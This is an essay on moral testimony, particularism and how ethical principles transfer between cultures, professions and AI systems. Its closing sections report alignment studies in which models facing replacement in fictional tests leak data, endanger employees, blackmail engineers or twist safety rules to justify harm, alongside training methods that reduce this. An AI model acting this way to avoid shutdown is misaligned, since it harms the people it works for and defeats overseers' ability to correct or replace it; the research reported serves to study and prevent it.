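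Andreas Mogensen argues that accepting a moral view on someone else's word seems troubling because people value authenticity, and a conviction taken from a friend may not seem to be one's own. He relies on familiar sayings about being true to oneself and deliberately leaves them imprecise, so he doesn't explain when such a conviction becomes one's own. If Eleanor gave up meat on a friend's word ten years ago and has brought up her children not to eat it, it seems strange to say that the conviction still belongs to her friend.

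Robert Howell makes a similar point about character. He thinks that a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together, whereas Eleanor might believe that eating meat is wrong and still feel only hunger when she sees a steak. Hills replies that beliefs people reach by themselves can be just as isolated from their feelings and motives, and that the right feelings may come later.

### The comparison with advice

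Sliwa's main argument is that people rely on moral testimony all the time when they take advice. In Sliwa's example, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's parents have offered what they can afford. The couple know that Tom's richer parents would be happy to pay more, but they are unsure whether it would be fair to ask. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust, and nobody finds this disturbing.

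They may have two good reasons to ask. They may be biased, since they will have to pay whatever their parents don't, and their friend may be better at judging fairness, which Sliwa compares to reading X-rays. Doctors learn by seeing many X-rays, and a beginner does well to ask her supervisor about the difficult ones. Karen Jones, who also wrote the paper with Schroeter, gives the example of Peter, who opposes sexism but recognizes only its most obvious forms. She argues that he should believe the women he lives with when they call a man sexist, even if he can't see why. A new nurse who can't tell whether a remark in the car park was made in confidence is in much the same position as Peter.

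Hills distinguishes taking advice, which means considering it critically and accepting or rejecting it on its merits, from trusting testimony, which means just believing it. Sliwa replies that Tom and Sara would be unwise to reconsider their friend's answer in this way, because the bias they were trying to avoid could then affect their decision. Lewis (2019) argues in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism* that those who appeal to advice face a trilemma over how to fill in the details of their examples. If Tom and Sara treat their friend's answer as just one piece of evidence, for instance, they are hardly deferring to her.

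The two sides are closer than they first appear. *Moral testimony pessimism* argues only that relying on moral testimony is bad in one respect, which leaves open that it may be best overall. Hills herself says that people who would judge badly should find someone to tell them what to do. She compares them to people who can't stop after one glass of wine and so shouldn't imitate a temperate person who has one. A 2013 blog post, *testimony and moral understanding*, argues that even if testimony doesn't bring understanding, people wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring reliable testimony.

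Jones and Schroeter add that people who decide something together must sometimes trust one another on moral matters, and that their deliberation can break down if they refuse. For example, an administrator who knows little about disability may have to sit on the committee that writes a university's disability policy. If he rejects every reason whose force he can't see, on the principle "convince me, or you must be wrong", he can block a good policy while believing he is being conscientious. They suggest that moral competence is a patchwork, so a person who judges well about justice in public life may judge badly about it at home.

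### A verdict, a principle, and a principle with its reasons

The new nurse has patients to look after today, so she has to accept a good deal on trust. How well she copes with new cases will depend partly on what her colleagues tell her. Suppose that three nurses join the clinic on the same day, and each believes what she hears:

- Nora hears a verdict: "It was wrong to tell that patient's brother about his conviction."
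- Ines hears a principle: "Keep what you are told in confidence."
- Ruth hears the same principle with a reason: "Patients should control who knows their private affairs."

Some weeks later, a nurse is changing a patient's dressing when his phone lights up, and she can't help reading a reminder about his appointment with a bankruptcy adviser. In the corridor, his sister asks the nurse whether anything is worrying him.

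If the nurse is Nora, she has one past case to go on, which involved a brother, a crime and a remark. This one involves a sister, a debt and a message on a screen. She may see that the two cases are alike, but nobody has told her which differences matter. Ines has a rule that doesn't apply, because the patient told her nothing. She may keep quiet because the case feels similar, but that doesn't follow from her rule. Ruth can reason that the patient's debts are his private affair and that he never chose to share them, so she shouldn't mention the message.

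Ruth's reason also helps when the principle covers too much. Another patient whispers, "Don't tell anyone, but the fire door upstairs won't close." If Ines follows her principle literally, she will keep this to herself. Ruth can see that the door is not part of the patient's private affairs, and she reports it.

But Ruth may know the reason without fully grasping it. She might decide that a man who leaves his phone face up doesn't mind who reads it, and tell his sister everything. And if her colleagues had given her a bad reason, she might extend the mistake to cases the principle alone would never have covered. Developers who train language models on written principles also have to decide whether to include the reasons for them.

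Ruth is more likely to get it right if she can ask questions. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that the hearer mainly defers to from cooperative testimony, and argues that the cooperative kind can be a source of moral understanding. If Ruth asks an older nurse, "What if he had left his phone face up?", and they talk it through, she may learn both the reason and how far it extends.

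### Teaching principles

Children often hear a verdict, a reason and a principle together. Erich Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, quotes the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's example of a typical remark to a toddler: "Don't do that, it hurts the cat, you mustn't be cruel." Jones argues that philosophers should take seriously the idea that all justified moral belief rests ultimately on testimony. Part of his evidence is that there are mathematical prodigies but apparently no moral ones, as we would expect if children had to learn morality from other people. But we would expect the same if moral judgement took long experience of friendships, quarrels and betrayals, which even a gifted child has not had time to acquire.

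Some particularists doubt that teaching principles does much good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David McNaughton considers principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", because people who rely on them tend to force complicated situations into familiar categories. Dancy describes a person who won't make the decision the facts obviously call for because he can't square it with an earlier one. Ines would fit these descriptions if she kept quiet about the fire door. Ruth learned both the same principle and its purpose, so the example counts more against teaching principles without reasons than against teaching them at all.

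Constantine Sandis suggests teaching the virtues. He is a generalist about virtues but a particularist about what people ought to do. On his view, "be kind" may hold without exception, although it doesn't follow that one should always act kindly. He thinks this makes moral education easier to explain, because the value of kindness stays the same from one lesson to the next. Dancy would object that even features such as kindness can count differently in different cases. Rebecca Stangl takes a position between them, arguing that a vice always counts against an act, whereas a virtue may not always count in favour, since a merciful act can be wrong partly because its mercy makes it unjust. If she is right, "don't be cruel" is a safer lesson than "be merciful". Whichever view is right, a child still has to learn which acts are cruel or kind. Hills observes that someone can know she should be kind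 and not patronising without knowing how to do it.

*Moral testimony* (Hills 2019) distinguishes two methods of teaching. "Transmission" gives pupils second-hand knowledge, as ordinary testimony does, and "propagation" gives them first-hand knowledge. A clinic could start with transmission, by giving newcomers the rule, and move towards propagation by discussing cases with them until they can judge for themselves.

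The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, in research on fields other than ethics, rules often outperform expert judgement. This may count against the view that moral rules are for novices and that experience eventually frees people from them. That view suits McDowell's comparison of moral judgement to perception, since people's sensitivities can become finer with practice. It is hard to know whether the research applies to ethics, because researchers can compare a doctor's prediction with what later happens to the patient, but they have no similar way to find out whether a nurse was right to keep a secret.

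An experienced nurse who no longer needs the rule may still have to teach it. If she always knows when to keep quiet but can only say "you'll see" when a newcomer asks why, she lacks one of Hills's six abilities, and the newcomer learns nothing that would help on another ward.

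## Moving principles between cultures and professions

Suppose the clinic's handbook goes further than another ward. A hospital abroad, where doctors usually give bad news to the family first, translates it for its nurses, and a software company copies a page of it into the rules for a chatbot. Nobody in either place knows the cases that led to the rule "keep what you are told in confidence". Both organizations have to decide whether the rule applies to them and, if so, what it requires.

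### How far a principle can travel

In *A Defense of Universal Principles and Common Morality in Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp (2016) argues that basic moral principles hold everywhere. He and Childress build medical ethics on four of them: respect for autonomy (people's right to make their own informed choices), nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. They take these from what they call the common morality, the requirements that all impartial and morally committed people accept, such as "tell the truth" and "rescue persons in danger". Each community or profession then specifies these requirements to suit its history, beliefs and circumstances. Two hospitals may have quite different informed consent rules, as long as both derive their rules from respect for autonomy and do not violate it.

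Beauchamp does not think that surveys of moral disagreement refute his claim that morally committed people in all cultures accept the same basic rules. He says researchers have studied what different cultures count as theft or promise-breaking and which exceptions they allow, but not whether any culture rejects the rules themselves. His own claim is therefore untested too. A fair test would be hard to design, because if researchers identify morally committed people by their acceptance of the basic rules, no culture can be a counterexample. Beauchamp knows that critics worry about this circularity, but he calls the problem "tedious and complicated" and does not pursue it.

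The bioethicist Søren Holm objects that Beauchamp and Childress started from American morality, so their account "does not travel well" to much of continental Europe. He would accept that the four principles point to something important in every culture if their content and strength could vary. Beauchamp replies that he already holds this view, since he expects specifications to vary. They still seem to disagree about how much a principle can change and remain the same.

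Others think that only a thin version of a principle can be transferred. The political theorist Michael Walzer popularized the contrast between thin and thick morality. A thin morality contains the few demands that strangers can agree on, while a thick one includes the institutions and beliefs that give those demands their meaning in a particular community. (This sense of "thick" differs from the one in "thick concepts" such as cruelty.) *A Matter of Principles?*, a First Things review of a book of essays on principlism, reports that one contributor, Courtney Campbell, complains that the four principles amount to a minimal morality for a community of strangers, which protects people's autonomy without any account of the self that has it. The hospital abroad could adopt "respect the patient" while its staff remained unsure whether a patient should decide alone or as a member of a family.

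People seldom regard their own thick morality as a local custom, and the reviewer observes that several of the book's critics of universal principles rely on such principles themselves. One, a Latin American liberation theologian, wants bioethics to see the other "as our fellow and equal", and another says that the African American tradition has universal significance.

Holism about reasons suggests a different limit. A holist would expect a principle to hold wherever its enablers are present and to fail where they are missing, whatever the distance. Patients at the clinic assume that a nurse will not talk to their relatives. If patients at the hospital abroad assume that she will, then telling her something is not a request to keep it from the family, and it gives her no reason to do so.

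A community might also treat an imported principle as only a proposal and deliberate afresh. Baker, in *Negotiating International Bioethics*, doubts that common morality can supply moral content for everyone. He argues that people who condemn slavery or sexism need a justification beyond consensus. He also quotes Beauchamp's answer that morality by its nature contains shared precepts, which people rely on when they judge other times and cultures. Habermas would want the people affected by a norm to argue about it themselves. The nurses abroad could do so by testing the handbook against their own cases. This would take time, and the most powerful participants might prevail, but it could reveal expectations that a translator would miss.

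### Whether to tell a patient about a terminal illness

These positions give different accounts of a disagreement that doctors meet in practice. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers shared the ethnic background of the people they interviewed, and all the Korean American and Mexican American respondents chose to answer in their native language. The questions were about a patient with incurable cancer that had spread to several parts of the body.

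| What respondents thought | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that he or she will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| The patient should be the main person to decide about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

Most Korean Americans (57%) and many Mexican Americans (45%) wanted the family to decide about life support. At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family the diagnosis and prognosis. The groups therefore agreed that someone should know, but differed over whether that should include the patient.

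The groups also differed in schooling, income and religion. When Blackhall and colleagues adjusted statistically for such differences, ethnic group was still the factor most closely related to all three answers. But they surveyed only older volunteers in one American county, and filled quotas for age and sex instead of drawing a random sample.

Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English-speaking Americans were more likely to favour telling the patient the diagnosis (83%, against 60% of the others) and the prognosis (62% against 44%). They were no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support (36% against 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). The more acculturated group had only about forty people, so the figures are rough. They suggest that "patient autonomy" combines two ideas, that patients should know their condition and that they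 should decide their treatment, and that people may adopt one without the other.

Ethnic group poorly predicted individuals' views. A guess that a Korean American respondent opposed telling the patient the diagnosis would have been wrong 47% of the time, and a guess that a European American favoured telling the patient the prognosis would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

### A different principle or a different specification

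The percentages do not show whether the groups disagreed about respect for autonomy or about what it requires. Respondents had to answer yes or no without knowing what the patient wanted. One who said no might have assumed that most patients would rather not know, but still expected the doctor to answer truthfully if asked. Another might have thought that the family could keep the truth from the patient whatever the patient said. Asking whether the doctor should still say nothing if the patient asks directly would have helped to distinguish these views.

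Even someone who answers yes to that question might not reject the principle. Beauchamp denies that respect for autonomy takes priority over the other three principles, so he can say that the respondent accepts it but thinks preventing harm matters more in this case. Only someone who gave the patient's wish no weight would clearly reject the principle. Because his theory can accommodate either answer, the survey gives it little support.

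The British physician Thomas Percival wrote in 1803 that when the truth could be fatal to a patient, the patient's right to it is "suspended, and even annihilated". According to Beauchamp, Percival thought that the duties to help and not to harm override the patient's autonomy, which suggests that one reason outweighs another. Percival's own words fit disabling better, because he says that the truth has lost its beneficial nature and become injurious, so that no right to it remains. A holist could say the same about a community in which bad news takes away a sick person's hope.

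American doctors followed something like Percival's rule until quite recently. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. Beauchamp acknowledges that traditional medical ethics neglected autonomy and that he and Childress included it partly for contemporary reasons. A principle may be valid for everyone before everyone recognises it, so the late acceptance of autonomy in American medicine doesn't prove that it is a local product. But defenders of common morality can hardly claim that medicine has long agreed on it.

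Later research suggests that some of the disagreement is about facts. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, a narrative review, describes a comparison of American and Japanese oncologists that included questions about telling children. Few doctors in either group left disclosure to the family, though the Japanese doctors were more likely to do so (16.3% against 6.9%). The gap was much larger for fear of stigma and isolation if the community found out, which 63.3% of the Japanese doctors reported, compared with 6.6% of the Americans. Doctors with the same principle could reach different decisions if cancer brought shame in one place and sympathy in the other, and their decisions might converge if the shame disappeared.

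Patients sometimes try to protect their families, too. A systematic review, *What are the palliative and end-of-life care needs and preferences of people*, includes interviews with 24 Latina women with metastatic cancer, who worried about burdening their relatives with the knowledge of how ill they were. A doctor who spoke to the family first because of the women's background might have imposed the burden they feared.

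Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to hear about their illness and make decisions themselves, or prefer to leave this to their families, and then respect the answer. They regard this as a broader view of autonomy and warn that forcing patients to make decisions they do not want to make may be another form of "doctor knows best". The proposal fits Beauchamp's theory well, because a patient who leaves everything to her son is making a choice about her own care.

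Asking patients how much they want to know is not neutral, however, since it lets the patient choose who makes the decision. A son who believes that the family should hear bad news on his mother's behalf may object to the question itself, because "How much would you like to know?" already hints at bad news. The hospital could remove the hint by asking every patient on admission, before anyone has a diagnosis. But the son may still object if he thinks that the choice was never his mother's to make, and then he and the doctor do disagree about the principle.

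### From medical ethics to AI ethics

The principles of medical ethics have also moved into AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cited a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena that found at least 84 public and private initiatives with published ethical principles for AI. He added that many had settled on principles close to the four of medical ethics. A European Commission expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability" (roughly, that people can understand an AI system and hold someone responsible for it). Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine, so far as they do, because of four things that AI development lacked.

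The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have fiduciary duties, both legal and professional, to put the patient's interests first. Developers in private companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. An insurer, its customers and the firm that writes its software may all want different things from the same program, and none of them has a claim to come first, as the patient does in medicine. Mittelstadt thinks that when their interests conflict, they compete over what a principle means instead of working it out together.

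Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association has been revising its code since 1847, often in response to scandals, and the code now gives detailed advice on many practices. The main computing associations, by contrast, had short codes with few specific norms. Their members came from many disciplines and might never learn whom their decisions had harmed.

Mittelstadt's third point is that medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents from earlier cases. He also argues that deriving a detailed norm from a principle requires choices that the principle does not dictate, so widespread agreement on the principle does not justify the norm. This argument would apply even to a field with good committees. Two teams might both endorse fairness, but one might give identical scores to applicants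 with identical records while the other adjusts for past discrimination. Each team has to defend its choice separately. The three opinions in Tarasoff illustrate the same problem, because all the justices could accept the rule on confidences but specified it very differently.

Finally, doctors are accountable. A negligent doctor may have to pay damages or lose her licence, while most software engineers don't need a licence. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. He therefore recommends, among other measures, licensing the developers of high-risk systems and building precedents from case studies of AI products in use.

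*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) agrees that AI development is a poor match for medicine but argues that borrowing medicine's principles doesn't have to depend on the match. If the four principles are universal, they apply to developers directly. Even explicability may not be a new principle, since it can be derived from others such as justice and respect for autonomy. For instance, someone refused a loan by a bank's program needs an explanation to contest the refusal.

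This reply gives developers a reason to accept the principles, but Mittelstadt mainly doubted that accepting them would change what companies do or justify their particular rules. Both doubts remain even if the principles are universal. The reply also depends on a disputed view of medicine. The philosopher Rosamond Rhodes argues that medical ethics is autonomous and unique to the profession. If she is right, its principles may not bind developers. Childress and Beauchamp answer in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (2021) that she misunderstands their theory and that her alternative has serious defects.

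Another reply is that a vague principle can change a profession's habits before anybody turns it into rules. Doctors who constantly hear about patients' autonomy may explain a treatment more carefully than the consent form requires. The same might happen among programmers, although the meta-analysis suggests that a company needs to do more than publish a code of ethics.

Some of what Mittelstadt found missing in 2019 now exists. OpenAI's Model Spec contains worked cases, like the one about the pregnant user and the restaurant, which offer much more specific guidance than the early lists of principles. But better guidance does not give a company a duty to put its users before its shareholders.

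### AI in places that already have norms

Mittelstadt asks what AI development lacks as a profession. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, focuses on the settings where people use AI, many of which already have well-developed norms. He thinks much work on AI ethics wrongly treats AI as new moral ground, and so encourages developers to invent principles when they should be learning the existing ones.

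Mussgnug builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum observes that every social setting has norms about who may pass on what information to whom. Patients expect a therapist to write down what they say, but not to sell it. A new practice that breaks such a norm violates contextual integrity at first sight, which is a reason to scrutinize the practice but doesn't prove it wrong. It may be justified if it serves the setting's purposes better than the old practice did. Mussgnug extends the theory from information to other norms, including professional methods and standards of evidence.

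Mussgnug's examples include mental health chatbots. Their makers offer something comparable to therapy, but some share users' data widely, for purposes such as targeted advertising. The non-profit Crisis Text Line faced criticism for sharing data with its commercial offshoot. On Mussgnug's account, therapists' existing privacy principle was enough to show what was wrong, without a new one for AI. He makes a similar criticism of programs that estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone data. People who measure poverty in the usual way have learned to test their measures and state their limits. Developers of these programs often do neither, and some programs underestimate extreme poverty, which could send aid to the wrong places.

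A therapy chatbot has a user in the position of a patient, so the company behind it can begin with a therapist's duties to that person. But much of the enforcement that holds therapists to those duties is missing. Mussgnug notes that regulators do not enforce the American health privacy law against mental health AI systems.

The danger is that established norms may be bad. In 1961, the norm among American doctors was to hide cancer diagnoses from patients, and a doctor who told the truth violated it. Nissenbaum's theory allows such a norm to be reformed, but only if the reformer can show that openness better serves the purposes of medicine. People who disagree about autonomy may also disagree about those purposes. Mussgnug recognises that entrenched norms can be harmful and calls his position only moderately conservative.

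It can also be hard to tell which setting a conversation belongs to. Someone may ask a chatbot to help with a birthday invitation, mention a friend's drinking, and end up describing her own. The chatbot starts as a writing assistant and becomes something closer to a counsellor, with no clear point at which the rules change.

### One system and several professions

*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (Asscher and Musolesi, 2026) examines how the two kinds of ethics overlap. A single language model may translate a contract, explain a diagnosis and write a program, often for people who would never have hired a professional. Human professions have their own norms. Doctors ask intrusive questions and sometimes put their patients ahead of other people, lawyers take their clients' side, and translators have obligations to both the text and the client. Most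 published principles for AI ignore these differences, but models still pick up professional norms, at least partially, from their training texts.

According to Asscher and Musolesi, a model's conduct in professional work depends on the professional norms it has absorbed, its general ethics, the relation between the two, and the details of the situation. Philosophers and professionals disagree about how professional and general ethics should relate. Many think general ethics should prevail in a conflict, and some think professional ethics should follow from ordinary morality. Asscher and Musolesi take no side, but they propose testing which norms a model favours by giving it a series of slightly different scenarios.

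Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to translate a letter from her mother's oncologist but leave out the sentence about how long her mother has to live. Faithfulness to the text favours translating everything, but the daughter commissioned the work. The mother may have a right to know, or she may have been glad to leave such matters to her daughter. A tester could present one version of the request in which the mother has asked to read the whole letter, another in which she has told her daughter to deal with the doctors, and a third that doesn't mention her wishes. If the chatbot cut the sentence in all three, it would be following the daughter's instructions without considering what the mother wanted.

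General tests of medical ethics may not reveal this. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) assesses language models' clinical ethics using the four principles, and describes autonomy as a patient's right to make informed decisions, including the right to refuse treatment. That description does not settle what to do with the letter when the mother has left everything to her daughter. The experts who write or check the answers to such a test have to choose a specification of the principle, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with them.

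### Checks before reusing a principle

Before the software company puts "keep what you are told in confidence" into its chatbot's rules, it could make these checks:

1. Find out what the rule is for. The clinic's nurses wanted patients to control who knows their private affairs, and the chatbot's users presumably want the same control. If the nurses had only wanted to stop gossip on the ward, the company would have much less reason to copy them.
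2. Look for circumstances that the rule relies on without mentioning them. A patient can see who else is in the room. A user can't see whether the company stores the conversation or lets its engineers read it, so the company may have to change its own practices before its chatbot can honestly invite a confidence.
3. Learn the norms that already govern the activity. If people use the chatbot as a counsellor, the rules that counsellors follow about records are a better starting point than a blank page. The company should also ask whether those rules still serve the people they are meant for.
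4. Ask the people whom the rule will affect, using questions specific enough to reveal disagreement. Nearly everyone will say yes to "Should it keep your secrets?" More of them will hesitate over "Should it alert your family if you say you want to die?"
5. Justify each detailed rule separately. Users who agree that secrets matter have not thereby agreed that the company may keep their conversations for thirty days.
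6. Decide who will answer for mistakes. A patient whose nurse has talked can complain to the ward manager, and the chatbot's users need someone who can investigate a complaint and change the rule.

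## Training AI on written principles, with and without their reasons

A company that has made these checks still has to get its chatbot to follow the rules. It can put them in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before every conversation, or it can train the model on them. Either way, it has to choose whether to give only the rule about confidences, add the reason for it, or spell out dozens of narrower rules for shift handovers, worried siblings and broken fire doors. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen differently, and several experiments in 2026 compared some of the options.

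### Rules and judgement in the two companies' documents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, these are OpenAI's fixed rules, rules that OpenAI may vary between products, instructions from developers who build on its models, requests from users, and guidelines that context alone can override. For example, a fixed rule forbids the model to help a user make a bomb, but a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing even if the user doesn't mention swearing. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found this order essentially unchanged.

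The levels work much like Horty's ranked defaults. The fixed rule outranks the request for a bomb, while the pirate request removes the guideline on swearing from consideration. But the nurses ranked danger above confidence, and OpenAI mostly ranks instructions by who gave them. That ranking can settle a conflict between a developer and a user, but it helps less when honesty conflicts with kindness in a single answer. OpenAI addresses that conflict separately, telling the model to be polite but not to tell white lies. For side effects such as deleting files, it lists considerations to balance, including whether an action can be undone and whether it is proportionate to the task. These are contributory principles, and OpenAI, like Ross, offers no formula for weighing them.

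OpenAI accepted in 2025 that a capable model might work out many of these rules for itself, but thought it impractical for a model to do so again in each conversation, and expected its behaviour to be less predictable if it did. Only earlier models needed some of the rules. In March 2026, OpenAI recalled that it had once told its models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, which later models learned to do in training. Other rules exist because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", OpenAI argued, people would have nothing definite to debate, and the model would decide for itself what to refuse. The company also doubted that explicit rules could cover everything that matters, such as how to avoid unpleasant surprises.

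The October 2026 version leaves more to the model's judgement. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed advice on style and added guidance on using context. A model helping a user compare job offers may consider her earlier remark that she likes predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets her correct it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against both following instructions only literally, which fails people in cases they did not foresee, and privately deciding what they "really" want, which substitutes the model's judgement for theirs. The model can tell a user that she may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction that she will change her mind as her decision.

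CNA says OpenAI's update echoes Anthropic's approach, since both companies now start from values. Mowshowitz thinks the two have moved further apart. In his view, OpenAI still writes rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. He regrets that OpenAI removed its sections on loving humanity and being curious along with the advice on style. McDowell drew a similar contrast between following a code and having a virtuous person's sensitivity. But Anthropic also tries to convey character through a text, and McDowell doubted that a text could convey it to a reader who did not already grasp it.

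Mowshowitz's main complaint is that in many of the new worked examples, several considerations support the same answer, so neither a reader nor a model can learn from them what to do in a difficult case. A casebook on Horty's model would have the same weakness if every factor in every case favoured the winning side, because no decision would then rank one reason above another. OpenAI itself had said in March that its examples should expose difficult conflicts and take a clear stance on them.

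Deliberation also shaped the Model Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and the company says it has acted on public criticism and on efforts to gather "democratic inputs". OpenAI was pleasantly surprised by how often its staff could reach consensus, especially once they had described a trade-off precisely enough to make their disagreement concrete. Toulmin noticed something similar on the National Commission, whose members agreed most easily when they took one class of cases at a time.

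### Explaining a value before giving examples

Developers usually pretrain a model to predict a vast body of text, then fine-tune it on conversations that show an assistant behaving as they wish. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, suspected that such conversations do not settle which principles the model learns, because the same good behaviour is compatible with many. Wittgenstein's pupil faced the same problem, since the examples he was given were compatible with many rules.

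Their remedy is an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They write a spec and generate a large and varied set of documents that discuss what it requires and why. The documents are internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. The model trains on these documents as it did on ordinary text, and only then trains on conversations that demonstrate the required behaviour.

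Li and colleagues illustrated the method with two specs that contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained the preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other by an attachment to things associated with America. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. They then asked the models about subjects that the fine-tuning had not covered. The copy with the affordability spec consistently preferred cheaper and more accessible things when asked about art, transport and fashion, and the copy with the American spec gave more pro-American answers to questions about economic and cultural policy.

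Copies that trained on the documents and then on general conversations, instead of the ones about cheese, extended the values less reliably to new subjects. The Decoder reports that the documents also had to explain the preference as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning both was not enough.

The cheese experiment varied only the reason and produced the kind of disagreement that two clinics can have over the same printed rule. It is good evidence that a written reason can determine how a model extends a set of examples. It gives no evidence that the method works better with good reasons, since love of America explained the taste for cream cheese as effectively as thrift did. If a developer wrote down a bad reason, its effects would probably spread just as widely.

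The main experiment concerned agentic misalignment, in which an AI system that can act on its own does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent reads messages suggesting that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this, for example by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about such temptations, explaining how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

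The fine-tuning conversations were simple exchanges of one question and one answer, quite unlike the test. Li and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning on conversations in which the model also writes out its reasoning before it answers. They based this comparison on one stage of deliberative alignment, a training method of OpenAI's. The figures are average rates of misaligned behaviour for two models from the Qwen family:

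| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning (deliberative-alignment baseline) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents greatly reduced misbehaviour in the older Qwen2.5. With Qwen3, training on conversations with reasoning had already removed most of the misbehaviour, and the documents halved what remained. The baseline reproduces only the supervised stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, so the table does not show how well the full method would have done.

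More fine-tuning narrowed the gap further. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents the same. If it had first trained on the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a given level of good behaviour. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the conversations contained no reasoning, and about ten times fewer if they did. But when Qwen3 was trained on the largest number of conversations with reasoning, its misalignment fell close to zero whether or not it had seen the documents. Li and colleagues concluded that their method might add little for developers who can do extensive training on reasoning, though they would need a harder test to find out.

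Learning theory suggests why reasons should help most when examples are few. A learner who knows what a rule is for can rule out many patterns that fit the examples, and so needs fewer examples. In the Qwen3 results, the conversations that caught up also contained written reasoning, so the results don't show that examples without reasons eventually do as well.

### Reasons or more detailed rules

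Li and colleagues compared explaining rules with adding more of them, using three specs that shared the same five core rules. The first stated only what each rule required. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. All the models received equal amounts of training text.

Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour. This fits poorly with the expectation that explanations would succeed where rules fail, and equally with the expectation that values would be too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar situation. The Decoder also reports that concrete guidance worked better than a general principle such as "behave like an ethical human".

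Explanations had a clearer advantage over subrules against one particular fault. Li and colleagues noticed that models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule so that it justified doing harm. A model might argue, for instance, that its own deletion was an irreversible action of the kind that a rule told it to prevent. They counted how often such arguments appeared in the models' reasoning:

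| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The first row supports Dancy's claim that rules can't prevent special pleading. The last row suggests that a rule is harder to twist when its purpose is written beside it, though Qwen3 seldom twisted rules in the first place. The count also depends on interpreting what the models wrote, and all of it comes from situations where a model faces replacement. Subrules might do better the more predictable the difficult cases are.

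### Good conduct and the reasons for it

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, a form of agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, while the test gave the model a goal, tools to pursue it and an opportunity to act unethically.

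The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios very similar to the test scenarios, kept about 10,000 records in which the AI did not take the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues then generated the examples with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception and object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the resulting responses. In one response, an AI that could improve its chances by altering performance data explains that this would falsify records, that the measure is unfair and that it should say so through the proper channels. Training on the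 best set of such responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much training text reduced it to about 1%.

Both sets of examples showed the AI doing the right thing, so the difference must come from the rest of what it wrote. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the ethical reasoning, and a check with equal numbers of examples gave similar results. But the instruction may also have made the responses more careful or more open about uncertainty. The experiment shows that correct verdicts were not enough, though it can't isolate how much the reasons contributed as clearly as the cheese experiment did.

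Training on scenarios so close to the test may also improve a model's results without making it safer in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some of these scenarios, and the model's rate of blackmail fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with broader methods.

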